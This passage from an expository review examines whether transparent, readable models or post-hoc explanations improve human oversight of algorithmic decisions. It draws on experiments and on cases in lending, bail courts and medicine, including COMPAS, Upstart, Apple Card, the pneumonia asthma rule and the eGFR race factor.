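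The length of the formula also seems to matter. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-variable formula did worst at guessing the model's output and at estimating prices. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues asked 1,000 people to work through models that researchers usually consider readable, and participants made more mistakes as the number of arithmetic operations grew. So a formula short enough to work through by hand can still be too long to help a busy caseworker.

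### Explanations and over-reliance

Nobody can show an operator a whole neural network in this way, so operators usually get a post-hoc explanation, which Rudin warns may be false. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether such explanations help people decide when to trust an AI. They noticed that in earlier studies where explanations improved people's accuracy, the AI alone was even more accurate. In that situation, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often tends to raise their accuracy.

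Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most influential words in a review or gave a short written argument for a test answer.

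On beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. Together they reached 89% without explanations and 88% with them, not a significant difference. The averages don't show that, on the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explanations raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews and so learned to rely on it less.

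The researchers also tried explanations written by a person, in case better explanations would help. These did not significantly improve accuracy on the reviews. Another version added evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of whether people catch errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so we can't tell whether clinicians would have rejected bad advice.

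Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, showed predictions from deliberately biased models to 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They assessed two patients without help and six with a model's predictions, three of which came from a biased model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

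About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the areas that most influenced the model. For the model biased by age, the heatmap highlighted features such as low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. Without any model, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
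| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, but the difference was not significant, with a confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. A moderate benefit is therefore possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not offset the full loss. Lack of training may partly explain the result. Healthcare Dive reported that nearly 67% of the participants did not know a model could be systematically biased, and someone who isn't looking for bias is unlikely to recognize a highlighted collarbone as a sign of it. The researchers also thought that a written description might work better than a picture.

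Specialists may not gain much from heatmaps either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but the second increase was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, so the medical evidence is still limited.

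### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It reported each result as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison.

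Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. In one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, people alone spotted 55% of fake hotel reviews, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. On bird photographs, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to ignore the AI. If so, an operator's knowledge of the work may protect against errors more than seeing the model does.

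A newer analysis by the same researchers partly conflicts with their earlier finding on explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People again did better with AI than without it, but this time the gain was larger when the AI provided an explanation. The researchers call this finding exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. The comparison also doesn't separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, so the gain could come from people accepting more good advice. An explanation from a language model is often extra material about the problem, which can help a person solve it without revealing how the model reached its answer.

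That analysis excluded simple predictive models and fixed rules, so it doesn't show whether a readable model is better than a black box. A smaller experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing this. In it, 280 people were asked to predict hourly bicycle rentals, and about half saw graphs of exactly how the model used each of its six variables, such as temperature and time of day. Among participants who had to choose whether to use the model, 63.9% of those who saw the graphs chose it, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't, a difference that was not significant. Letting participants adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles had a much larger effect, raising the share who chose it from 51.1% to 73.9%.

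People who saw the graphs were off by 109 bicycles on average, compared with 116 for those who didn't. This difference was not significant either, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Bohlen and colleagues estimate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect of that size reliably. They showed the graphs only once, before the predictions began, so some people may have ignored or forgotten them.

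### What developers can find in a readable model

The apartment experiments contain some evidence in favour of transparency. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could invent an apartment that their model would misprice because they had read the formula and noticed how much a bathroom added to the predicted price. They point out that a black box would have made this harder. Seeing the formula thus helped the researchers, who had time to study it and were looking for weaknesses, even though it had not helped the participants.

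*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

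The team also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules, one of which assigned patients with asthma a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was effective enough to bring their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that lowered their risk.

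The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by removing asthma from the data, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have survived more often because they received more intensive care. The team therefore chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but let them change the weight on asthma directly.

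Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, with a more flexible readable model. The model adds up a separate risk score for each variable and for a few pairs of variables, and a doctor can inspect each score as a graph. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a black-box method. The graphs showed the asthma pattern again, along with a lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more intensive care. An expert could delete or redraw any graph that seemed dangerous.

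Validating the model against other past patients' outcomes would have made the asthma pattern look correct, because those with asthma had also received intensive care. A hospital relying on outcomes alone might have had to send people with asthma home and count the deaths to discover the mistake. The target was wrong because the model predicted the risk of death under the usual care, while the hospital needed to know the risk without it. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), a set of lecture slides, describes the original pneumonia model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

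Readability made the fault easy to find, but somebody still had to read the rule and know enough medicine to distrust it. The decision may also have caused harm, because a model with a lower AUC is worse at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones and could have sent home some people who needed a hospital bed. No one used the neural networks on patients, so we can't compare the harm the two choices would have caused.

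### Searching for a fault nobody suspects

Developers who work with images usually can't read their model in this way and must rely on explanation tools. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether these tools reveal spurious cues, which are features that predict the answer in the training data but have no real connection to it. They planted cues in X-rays and dog photographs, for example by adding a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They then trained models that depended so heavily on the cues that adding one to a different image usually changed the model's answer.

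The study tested three kinds of tool. One highlights influential parts of an image, another measures how much the model relies on a concept the user names, and the third finds the training images that most affected a prediction. The first two could detect a visible cue, such as a tag or stripes, if the tester already knew what to look for, but they were less effective for a blurred background. When the tester did not know about the cue and examined only ordinary images, none of the tools reliably distinguished a faulty model from a sound one. Highlighting also sometimes suggested that a sound model depended on a cue it did not use.

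A study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, gave similar results. Participants decided whether to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. No tool helped them unless the researchers had told them about possible spurious cues. Even then, only the tool for testing named concepts helped, and only when the cues were visible.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes, more hopefully, that some explanation tools may detect cues nobody knew about in advance, and it proposes a way to compare different kinds of tool on this task. But a score may pick up small differences between the explanations of faulty and sound models that a person would miss, especially a developer who has no sound model for comparison. Current tools therefore seem better at confirming suspected problems than at revealing unsuspected ones. The readable pneumonia rules,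 by contrast, revealed a problem that nobody had thought to test for.

### From online tasks to deployed systems

Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that details which help a developer may overwhelm a user, while a simpler version may not satisfy a regulator. The experiments fit the first part of this argument. Seeing the model seems most useful to developers and subject experts who can study a readable model before anyone relies on it, and least useful to operators who judge one case after another. The evidence about operators is stronger because it comes from randomised experiments, while the pneumonia project is a single case history.

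Online experiments may underestimate what professionals can do. Participants typically spend less than half an hour on an unfamiliar task, and a mistake costs them a small bonus at most. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people recruited through online work platforms benefited less from AI than other participants did. But heatmaps gave the clinicians and neurosurgeons no significant protection or gain in accuracy either, so inexperience is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

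Deployment also differs from these experiments in ways that could change the result in either direction. A caseworker who uses the same formula for two years may learn where it goes wrong, which someone can't do in twenty minutes. But half the predictions that Jabbour and colleagues showed to clinicians came from a biased model, and operators of a system that is wrong once in a hundred cases have less reason to stay alert. A manager may also discourage them from overruling it.

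The experiments also provide little evidence about people outside the organisation. A benefit claimant who sees a formula may notice that it uses the wrong income, even if the official in charge would not. Only evidence from systems in use can test the correction claim.

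## Measured outcomes in lending and criminal courts

Lenders and courts keep good records of what follows their decisions, such as which borrowers stopped paying and which defendants missed a hearing. Both use tools that range from short points-based scores to machine-learning models, so researchers can sometimes compare opaque and transparent systems on the same cases.

Nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid or a jailed defendant would have turned up for trial, so the records lack these outcomes. Researchers have to estimate them, and any claim that a tool outperforms the people it would replace depends on how accurate those estimates are.

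### Mortgages and machine learning

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, asked how American mortgage borrowers would fare if lenders replaced logistic regression with machine learning. They fitted both kinds of model to the same loan records and compared the default risk each predicted for the same borrower. A borrower gains if the new model predicts a lower risk, since that usually means a lower interest rate.

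About half of Black and Hispanic borrowers gained. The share was roughly ten percentage points higher among white and Asian borrowers. In a simple model of the mortgage market, the change also widened differences in interest rates, both between and within groups.

A complex model might do this by inferring a borrower's race from other variables, or simply by fitting relationships that a logistic regression is too rigid to capture. Suppose default risk climbs slowly as income falls, then steeply below $30,000. A model with a single slope understates the risk of the poorest borrowers and overstates it for people slightly better off. A flexible model corrects both errors, so a group with more members at the bottom fares worse on average, even if the model neither uses nor infers race. Fuster and colleagues attribute most of the effect to this flexibility.

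No lender set prices with the new model, so these results are predictions about a market. They also don't clearly support the frequency claim, because the machine-learning model predicted default better than the regression did. Some of the borrowers who were worse off under the new model had benefited from an error that it removed. Their losses can still be unjust, given the history behind racial differences in wealth. But publishing the model would not prevent them, because a readable formula with an extra penalty for incomes below $30,000 would hurt the same people.

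### Errors from thin credit files

Credit scores are less accurate for some groups than for others. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured the difference using a panel of credit records covering 50 million Americans. Their measure of accuracy was AUC, which here reflects how well a score ranks people who default as riskier than people who don't. The AUC of VantageScore 3.0, a widely used commercial score, was 7% to 9% lower for mortgage applicants who belonged to a minority or had low incomes than for other applicants.

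To include people whom mortgage lenders had refused, Blattner and Nelson checked whether those applicants later defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. Default on other debts is an imperfect substitute for mortgage default, but the two were highly correlated among approved borrowers.

They then tested whether better modelling would close the gap. Using data on about 365,000 mortgage applicants, they trained a logistic regression on 35 variables and two machine-learning models on 219 variables. The models performed about as well as the commercial score and were also less accurate for the disadvantaged groups. Training a separate model for each group had virtually no effect on the gap, nor did giving the smaller group more weight in training reduce it.

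Much of the trouble lies in the credit files themselves, as the AUC of the commercial score for different kinds of file shows.

| Credit file | AUC |
|---|---|
| One or two accounts | 0.72 |
| 10 to 14 accounts | 0.85 |
| No past default | 0.82 |
| A past default of 90 days or more | 0.72 |

Minority applicants were roughly twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts, and roughly twice as likely to have a severe default on file. Such differences explained 46% to 53% of the gap, depending on the group. Most of the rest appeared among people who had never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson tried adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit files omit, but this did not narrow the gap. Another possible explanation is that people in these groups have less stable earnings, which makes a first missed payment harder for any model to predict.

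Noise in a score does harm even when the score is right on average. A sensible lender who knows that a score is noisy gives it less weight and relies more on what is typical for the applicant's group. With a single score, the lender's best estimate of an applicant's quality is

estimate = (h × score + h₀ × average) / (h + h₀)

where h is the precision of the score (one divided by the variance of its noise) and h₀ measures how tightly applicants cluster around the average. Suppose the average is 60, the lender approves anyone above 72, and two applicants both score 80. If h is 4 and h₀ is 1, the estimate is 76 and the lender approves. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise in minority applicants' scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large, which cuts h to about 0.83. The estimate then falls to 69, and the lender refuses someone with an identical score.

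In a simulation of the mortgage market, making credit scores as precise for minority applicants as for other applicants would reduce the gap in approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders would otherwise have refused even though lending to them made economic sense. A refusal also leaves the applicant with little credit history, which makes their next score imprecise too.

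Regulators periodically examine how well American banks serve poorer neighbourhoods, and banks lend more freely there shortly before an examination. Blattner and Nelson used the extra loans to estimate which applicants are near the cutoff for approval and whether borrowers who only just qualify repay. The examinations had a weaker effect on lending to low-income applicants than to minority applicants, so the estimates for low-income applicants are less reliable.

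The choice between a regression and machine learning hardly matters for this source of harm. But all of the models were trained on the same kind of credit file, so the result doesn't show whether other information about applicants would help.

### Upstart's approvals and its monitor

Upstart, an American lending platform, combines machine learning with facts that credit files lack, including an applicant's education and employment history. In 2017 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gave Upstart a no-action letter, a promise not to pursue a company over specified legal questions. In return, Upstart had to compare its model with a hypothetical one that used ordinary credit data and no machine learning.

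Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants and lowered average interest rates by 16%, according to the CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group that Upstart tested. Applicants under 25 were 32% more likely to be approved, and people with credit scores from 620 to 660 were approved about twice as often.

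Upstart ran these simulations itself, and the CFPB did not repeat them. They don't separate the effect of the model from that of the additional data, so a logistic regression with the same data might have achieved much of the gain. More approvals are a benefit only if the new borrowers can repay, and the published summary gives no default rates.

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged people more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve minorities. Upstart disputed this, but agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model. Before the testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores. It grouped them by graduates' income instead, with an adjustment so that colleges serving mainly one racial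 group were not on average at a disadvantage.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024) reports no evidence that any single variable served mainly as a stand-in for race, sex or age, but it does report a marked gap in approvals for Black applicants. The firm and its statisticians measured gaps partly with the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's. If a lender approves 50% of white applicants and 43% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.86. When the ratio was below 0.90, the team looked for a model that served the business equally well with a smaller gap.

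This finding is consistent with the earlier figures. Upstart had compared its model with an older kind of model, whereas the monitor compared Black applicants with white applicants under the same model. Both groups' chances can improve while a gap between them remains. Relman Colfax also noted that such gaps are not unusual in other credit models, so the finding is weak evidence about whether Upstart's opacity made things worse.

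The team found an alternative that would probably have been viable and would have reduced the gap. Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up for it. Suppose the existing model scores 80, with a margin of error of one point, and the fairer model scores 79.5. The monitor would accept the fairer model because its score is within the existing model's margin of error. Upstart wanted to test the difference directly. Since both models make predictions about the same borrowers, a half-point difference can be statistically clear even though each score is uncertain by itself. The monitor replied that such a difference can still be too small to matter in business. The existing model and the alternative were essentially indistinguishable at predicting default alone, without early repayment.

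Both models belonged to the same Rashomon set, a set of similarly accurate models, by the monitor's standard. The fairer model was also complex, and the monitor found it by changing the training settings and the mix of variables.

To reveal the approval gap, the monitor needed access to the model, data on applicants and permission to publish, but not a readable formula. Technical opacity did limit the search for proxies for race. A machine-learning model can combine several seemingly neutral variables into a close proxy, and the monitor's method could test only the input variables, not their combinations. With a points score, a reader could at least list every combination.

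Upstart's model also changed faster than outsiders could examine it. The company updated the model before the monitor had finished the analysis that identified the fairer alternative, so the monitor could only recommend a method for future versions. In April 2022 Upstart told the CFPB it planned to add a significant number of new variables. The CFPB wanted time to evaluate them, and Upstart asked to end its no-action letter so it could add them without approval. Its partner banks had made 1.3 million loans the year before. A lender could revise a published formula just as often, but reviewing ten changed weights takes much less time than retesting a model with many new variables.

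### Apple Card

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain why, and he blamed a "black box" algorithm. One of Apple's co-founders reported a similar difference between his limit and his wife's.

The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions for Apple Card. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes a statistical analysis of nearly 400,000 New York applicants, which showed that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics got similar results. The department found no unlawful discrimination. When it asked about the individuals who had complained, the bank could name the factors behind every decision, such as income, debts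 and missed payments.

The model was therefore opaque to customers but not to the bank, nor to the regulator once it asked. American law required the bank to give reasons only when it refused credit, so someone who got a card with a very low limit had no right to an explanation. New cardholders had to wait six months to appeal their limit. After the complaints spread, the bank dropped the waiting period and raised both women's limits to match their husbands'. The New York State Department of Financial Services criticised the bank's transparency and customer service, and its findings fit the correction claim better than the frequency claim.

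Comparing people with equivalent credit characteristics can miss unequal treatment that may have shaped those characteristics. Spouses in the couples who complained often had different credit files, for instance because only one of them was named on the mortgage. If that is more often the husband, a model that treats identical files the same way will still give many wives less credit. A published points score would have the same thin-file problem.

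Apple Card did harm many customers, but through ordinary failures of billing and customer service rather than the scoring algorithm at the centre of the public controversy. In October 2024 the CFPB penalised both companies behind the card for these failures, ordering Goldman Sachs to pay $19.8 million in redress and a $45 million penalty, and Apple to pay a $25 million penalty. Goldman Sachs had misled customers about whether purchases of Apple devices would automatically go onto an instalment plan and about how it applied refunds. *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra* puts the number of affected users in the hundreds of thousands and lists harms including wrongful charges, mishandled disputes and damaged credit reports.

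### Plain rules and ordinary credit scores

Simple lending rules have also caused trouble. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. The state alleged that Earnest had used a rule that automatically refused applicants because of their immigration status. It also objected to the scoring model's use of the average default rate at an applicant's college, which it said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. These were allegations, not court findings. But an automatic refusal is as easy to understand as a lending rule can be, and the people who ran it evidently either saw no problem with it or did not mind.

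The most widespread of these failures was a software error. For about three weeks in March and April 2022, Equifax, one of the three main American credit bureaus, sent some lenders incorrect credit scores. Equifax said that scores changed by 25 points or more for fewer than 300,000 people. The faulty code calculated facts about borrowers that were then used in the scoring formulas, so even a simple, published formula would have produced wrong scores. The error spread widely because so many lenders depended on the same bureau, not because the system was complex.

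Errors in individual credit reports are even more common. *Fair lending needs explainable models for responsible recommendation* (Chen, 2018) cites a government study in which 5% of Americans had mistakes in their reports that could lead to worse loan terms. Chen, then a researcher at the bank Capital One, argued that explainable decisions help lenders find and correct such mistakes. For example, an applicant who is told she was refused because of a missed car payment can point out that she has never owned a car. Enabling such corrections was one purpose of the 1974 duty to give reasons, but applicants can correct these mistakes only if the reasons they are given are the true ones.

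These cases don't show how often such systems fail. Upstart had an independent monitor and Apple Card had a famous complainant, but most lenders have had neither, so which problems became public depended heavily on outside scrutiny.

### A bail rule with two inputs

Criminal courts offer a closer comparison. After an arrest, an American judge must often decide whether to release the defendant without bail until the trial. *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017) studied 165,000 cases of nonviolent offences from one large city and built two tools to predict who would miss a court date. One was a random forest, a black-box method that averages many decision trees, and it used 64 facts about the charge and the defendant. The other was a points score that used two such facts.

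| Age | Points | Court dates missed before | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

To make the score, the researchers fitted a logistic regression on age and missed court dates, scaled the weights so that the largest was 10, and rounded them. If the largest weight had been 1.5, for example, a weight of 0.9 would have become 6. A judge could then release everyone with fewer than 10.5 points. A 40-year-old who has missed one court date gets 2 points for age and 6 for the missed date, so the judge would release them. A 22-year-old with the same record has 12 points and would have to post bail.

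Jung and colleagues estimated that the two tools would perform almost identically at every threshold. The judges in the data released 69% of defendants without bail, and 13.3% of all defendants missed a court date. If judges had followed the simple rule with a 10.5-point threshold, they would have released 84% without bail, and 13.6% of all defendants would have missed a court date. About half as many people would have needed money for bail.

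The judges' inconsistency explains part of this. Some released more than 90% of defendants and others only half. Judges released young defendants who had missed four or more court dates about as often as defendants who were much older and had missed one. Any rule that every judge follows removes that kind of variation, whether or not anyone can read the rule.

The comparison with judges needs caution because of the gap in the records. Where the rule and the judge agreed, the researchers used what really happened. Where they disagreed, they used a prediction from a separate model trained on similar defendants:

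estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ [actual outcome if rule and judge agree; predicted outcome if they don't]

A judge may have noticed that a defendant seemed ready to leave town, and if the records omit this, the prediction will underestimate the risk of releasing him. Strict and lenient judges leave different outcomes missing, so Jung and colleagues checked whether their estimates changed when they analysed each judge's cases separately. They concluded that the results were robust. The comparison between the points score and the random forest is more reliable, because the researchers used the same predictions to fill in missing outcomes for both.

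This is evidence against the frequency claim, but not in favour of opacity. The black box made as many mistakes as the readable score, which is what Rudin expects for structured data. Jung and colleagues also found simple rules competitive in many, but not all, of 22 other datasets. Anyone reading the rule can also see its least comfortable feature, which is that an 18-year-old starts with eight points for being young. A random forest that relied on age just as heavily would attract less argument.

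### COMPAS and its error rates

COMPAS, the secret score that Rudin compared with a list of three rules, made risk scores controversial. The company Northpointe sold COMPAS to American courts and prisons. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an analysis of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica obtained their scores through a public-records request and checked who was charged with a new offence within two years.

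| Outcome and label | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but labelled higher risk | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Did reoffend, but labelled lower risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |

Northpointe replied that the score was equally reliable for both groups. Of the people labelled higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to reoffend. The label therefore implied a similar chance of reoffending for both groups, which is a form of calibration.

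Both sets of figures are correct, and the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why they conflict. For any yes-or-no label,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Unless a risk label is perfect, it cannot have the same positive predictive value, false negative rate and false positive rate in two groups that reoffend at different rates. Suppose each group has 100 people. In both, 60% of the people labelled high-risk reoffend (the positive predictive value), and 40% of the people who reoffend are labelled low-risk (the false negative rate). If 50 people in the first group reoffend, 30 of them are labelled high-risk, and so are 20 of the 50 who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. If 40 people in the second group reoffend, 24 of them are labelled high-risk, and so are 16 of the 60 who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of about 27%.

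The formula does not depend on how the label was produced. A published points score used in Broward County would have faced the same conflict, so ProPublica's figures are not evidence that secrecy caused the disparity. They do show what outcome validation can achieve, since reporters who never saw the scoring formula measured its errors more thoroughly than most of the courts that relied on it.

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid used the same records to test whether complexity made COMPAS more accurate. The company's questionnaire covers up to 137 items. COMPAS was correct for about 65% of defendants, while a simple model that used only age and the number of earlier convictions was correct for about 67%. Online volunteers with no legal training, who read a short description of each defendant, were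 about as accurate. The records show new charges in one county rather than new crimes, many of which never lead to an arrest, but that limitation applies to both tools.

Secrecy did matter when people tried to challenge their scores. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The sentencing report included a COMPAS score that rated him high risk, and he received six years in prison. He appealed because he could not inspect the formula. Katsikopoulos and Canellas recount in *Decoding human behavior with big data?* that the state's supreme court allowed courts to use COMPAS "properly" but never defined the word. The court also said that Loomis would have received the same sentence without the score. If so, the score did not measurably harm him, but it is unclear why the trial court needed it.

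Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, was up for parole when he discovered that someone had answered a question on his COMPAS form incorrectly. He could not prove how much the answer had raised his score because the weights were a trade secret. With a points table like Jung's, he could have calculated the difference himself. His case is a clear example of the correction claim. The cause was secrecy, and there is no indication that the formula was too complex to follow.

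### What judges do with a score they can read

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is the best-known published alternative. It uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, and anyone can look up the points for each. It produces one score for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a warning flag for violence. Publishing the formula removes the obstacle that Rodríguez faced, but the score can still do little good if judges ignore it, or do harm if they apply it unevenly.

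A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score, which came from a short checklist at first and from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) starting in 2013. The law also made release without cash bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Megan Stevenson analysed more than a million cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She found that judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits within a few years. Missed court dates and new offences also rose slightly. After accounting for regional trends, she found no effect on racial differences in detention.

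In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright studied the first bail decision. After the law took effect, judges overrode the recommended release more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Judges in whiter counties also changed their decisions more in response to the law. As a result, the racial gap in first bail decisions grew. The score, the recommendation and the law were all public, and the harm arose because judges were free to depart from the recommendation.

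Studies of this type compare decisions before and after a law, so they measure what judges actually did, which Jung and colleagues could only simulate. But other things changed in Kentucky during the same years, which makes the law's effect harder to isolate. The studies also compare decisions made with a score to decisions made without one, so they can't rule out that a secret tool would have led judges to behave the same way.

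The outcome was similar in Virginia, where judges used a risk score in sentencing. Katsikopoulos and Canellas report that Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found longer sentences for people with higher scores and shorter ones for people with lower scores, but no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges seemed to rely on the scores less over time.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives the cleanest evidence about the PSA. Whether the judge received the PSA report at a first hearing depended on whether the case number was even or odd. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2023) reported that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues later analysed 1,891 cases from the trial and found that the PSA did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about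 cash bail, and that following its recommendations without a judge would have led to worse decisions.

That last result seems to conflict with the estimate by Jung and colleagues that a points score would beat most judges. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Jung and colleagues fitted their score to the city where they tested it, while the PSA is a national tool. Their city had many judges who disagreed widely, while the Wisconsin trial followed a single court. The trial also weighed several kinds of bad outcome, not only missed hearings. Random assignment makes the Wisconsin finding more trustworthy for that court, but the finding may not hold where judges are less consistent.

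None of these studies randomly assigned an opaque tool to some live cases and a transparent tool to others. A trial could easily do this with the Wisconsin method, using the PSA for even-numbered cases and a random forest for odd-numbered ones, but it would need to be large. If 13% of defendants miss a hearing with one tool and 15% with the other, the trial needs about 4,700 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Jung and colleagues' results suggest that the true difference may be much smaller.

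Testing the correction claim would take a different kind of trial, in which researchers assign different tools to many courts or lenders and record how long each court or lender takes to notice a fault. Thousands of cases from one faulty tool would count as only one fault, because a wrong weight or a coding error affects every case the tool scores.

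## Measured outcomes in medicine

Unlike a lender, a hospital often finds out what happened to the people a system passed over. A cancer missed at screening usually causes symptoms later, and untreated sepsis soon makes a patient visibly worse. It is therefore easier to check a system against actual outcomes in much of medicine than in lending or the courts. Medicine also has a long record of formulas and rules that went wrong even though staff could read every term.

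### A kidney formula with a term for race

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. Measuring it directly takes hours, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*, a page from the American government's kidney research institute, gives the formula that was most common in the United States before 2021:

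eGFR = 141 × min(SCr/κ, 1)^α × max(SCr/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

SCr is the creatinine level in milligrams per decilitre, κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α matters only when creatinine is below κ. The last factor raised the estimate by 15.9% for every Black patient.

Frazier, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Filtering Race Out of GFR Calculation*, describe two 55-year-old women with the same creatinine level, 2.8. One is Black and the other is not. For both, SCr/κ is 4, so without the last factor the formula gives

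141 × 4^−1.209 × 0.993^55 × 1.018 ≈ 18

Multiplying by 1.159 raises the Black woman's estimate to 21. An American adult who is not on dialysis starts to build up waiting time for a transplant only at an estimate of 20 or less, and waiting time strongly affects who gets a kidney. The Black woman would therefore not start building up waiting time until her kidneys got worse. In general, a Black patient's estimate reached 20 only when the formula would have given about 17 without the race factor.

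The factor comes from a 1999 study, which concluded that Black patients had more creatinine in their blood at the same GFR and adjusted for the difference. Frazier and colleagues say that the adjustment rested on a flawed belief that Black patients have more muscle on average. Even a real average difference can mislead when a strict cut-off depends on it, because it may not hold for patients near the cut-off.

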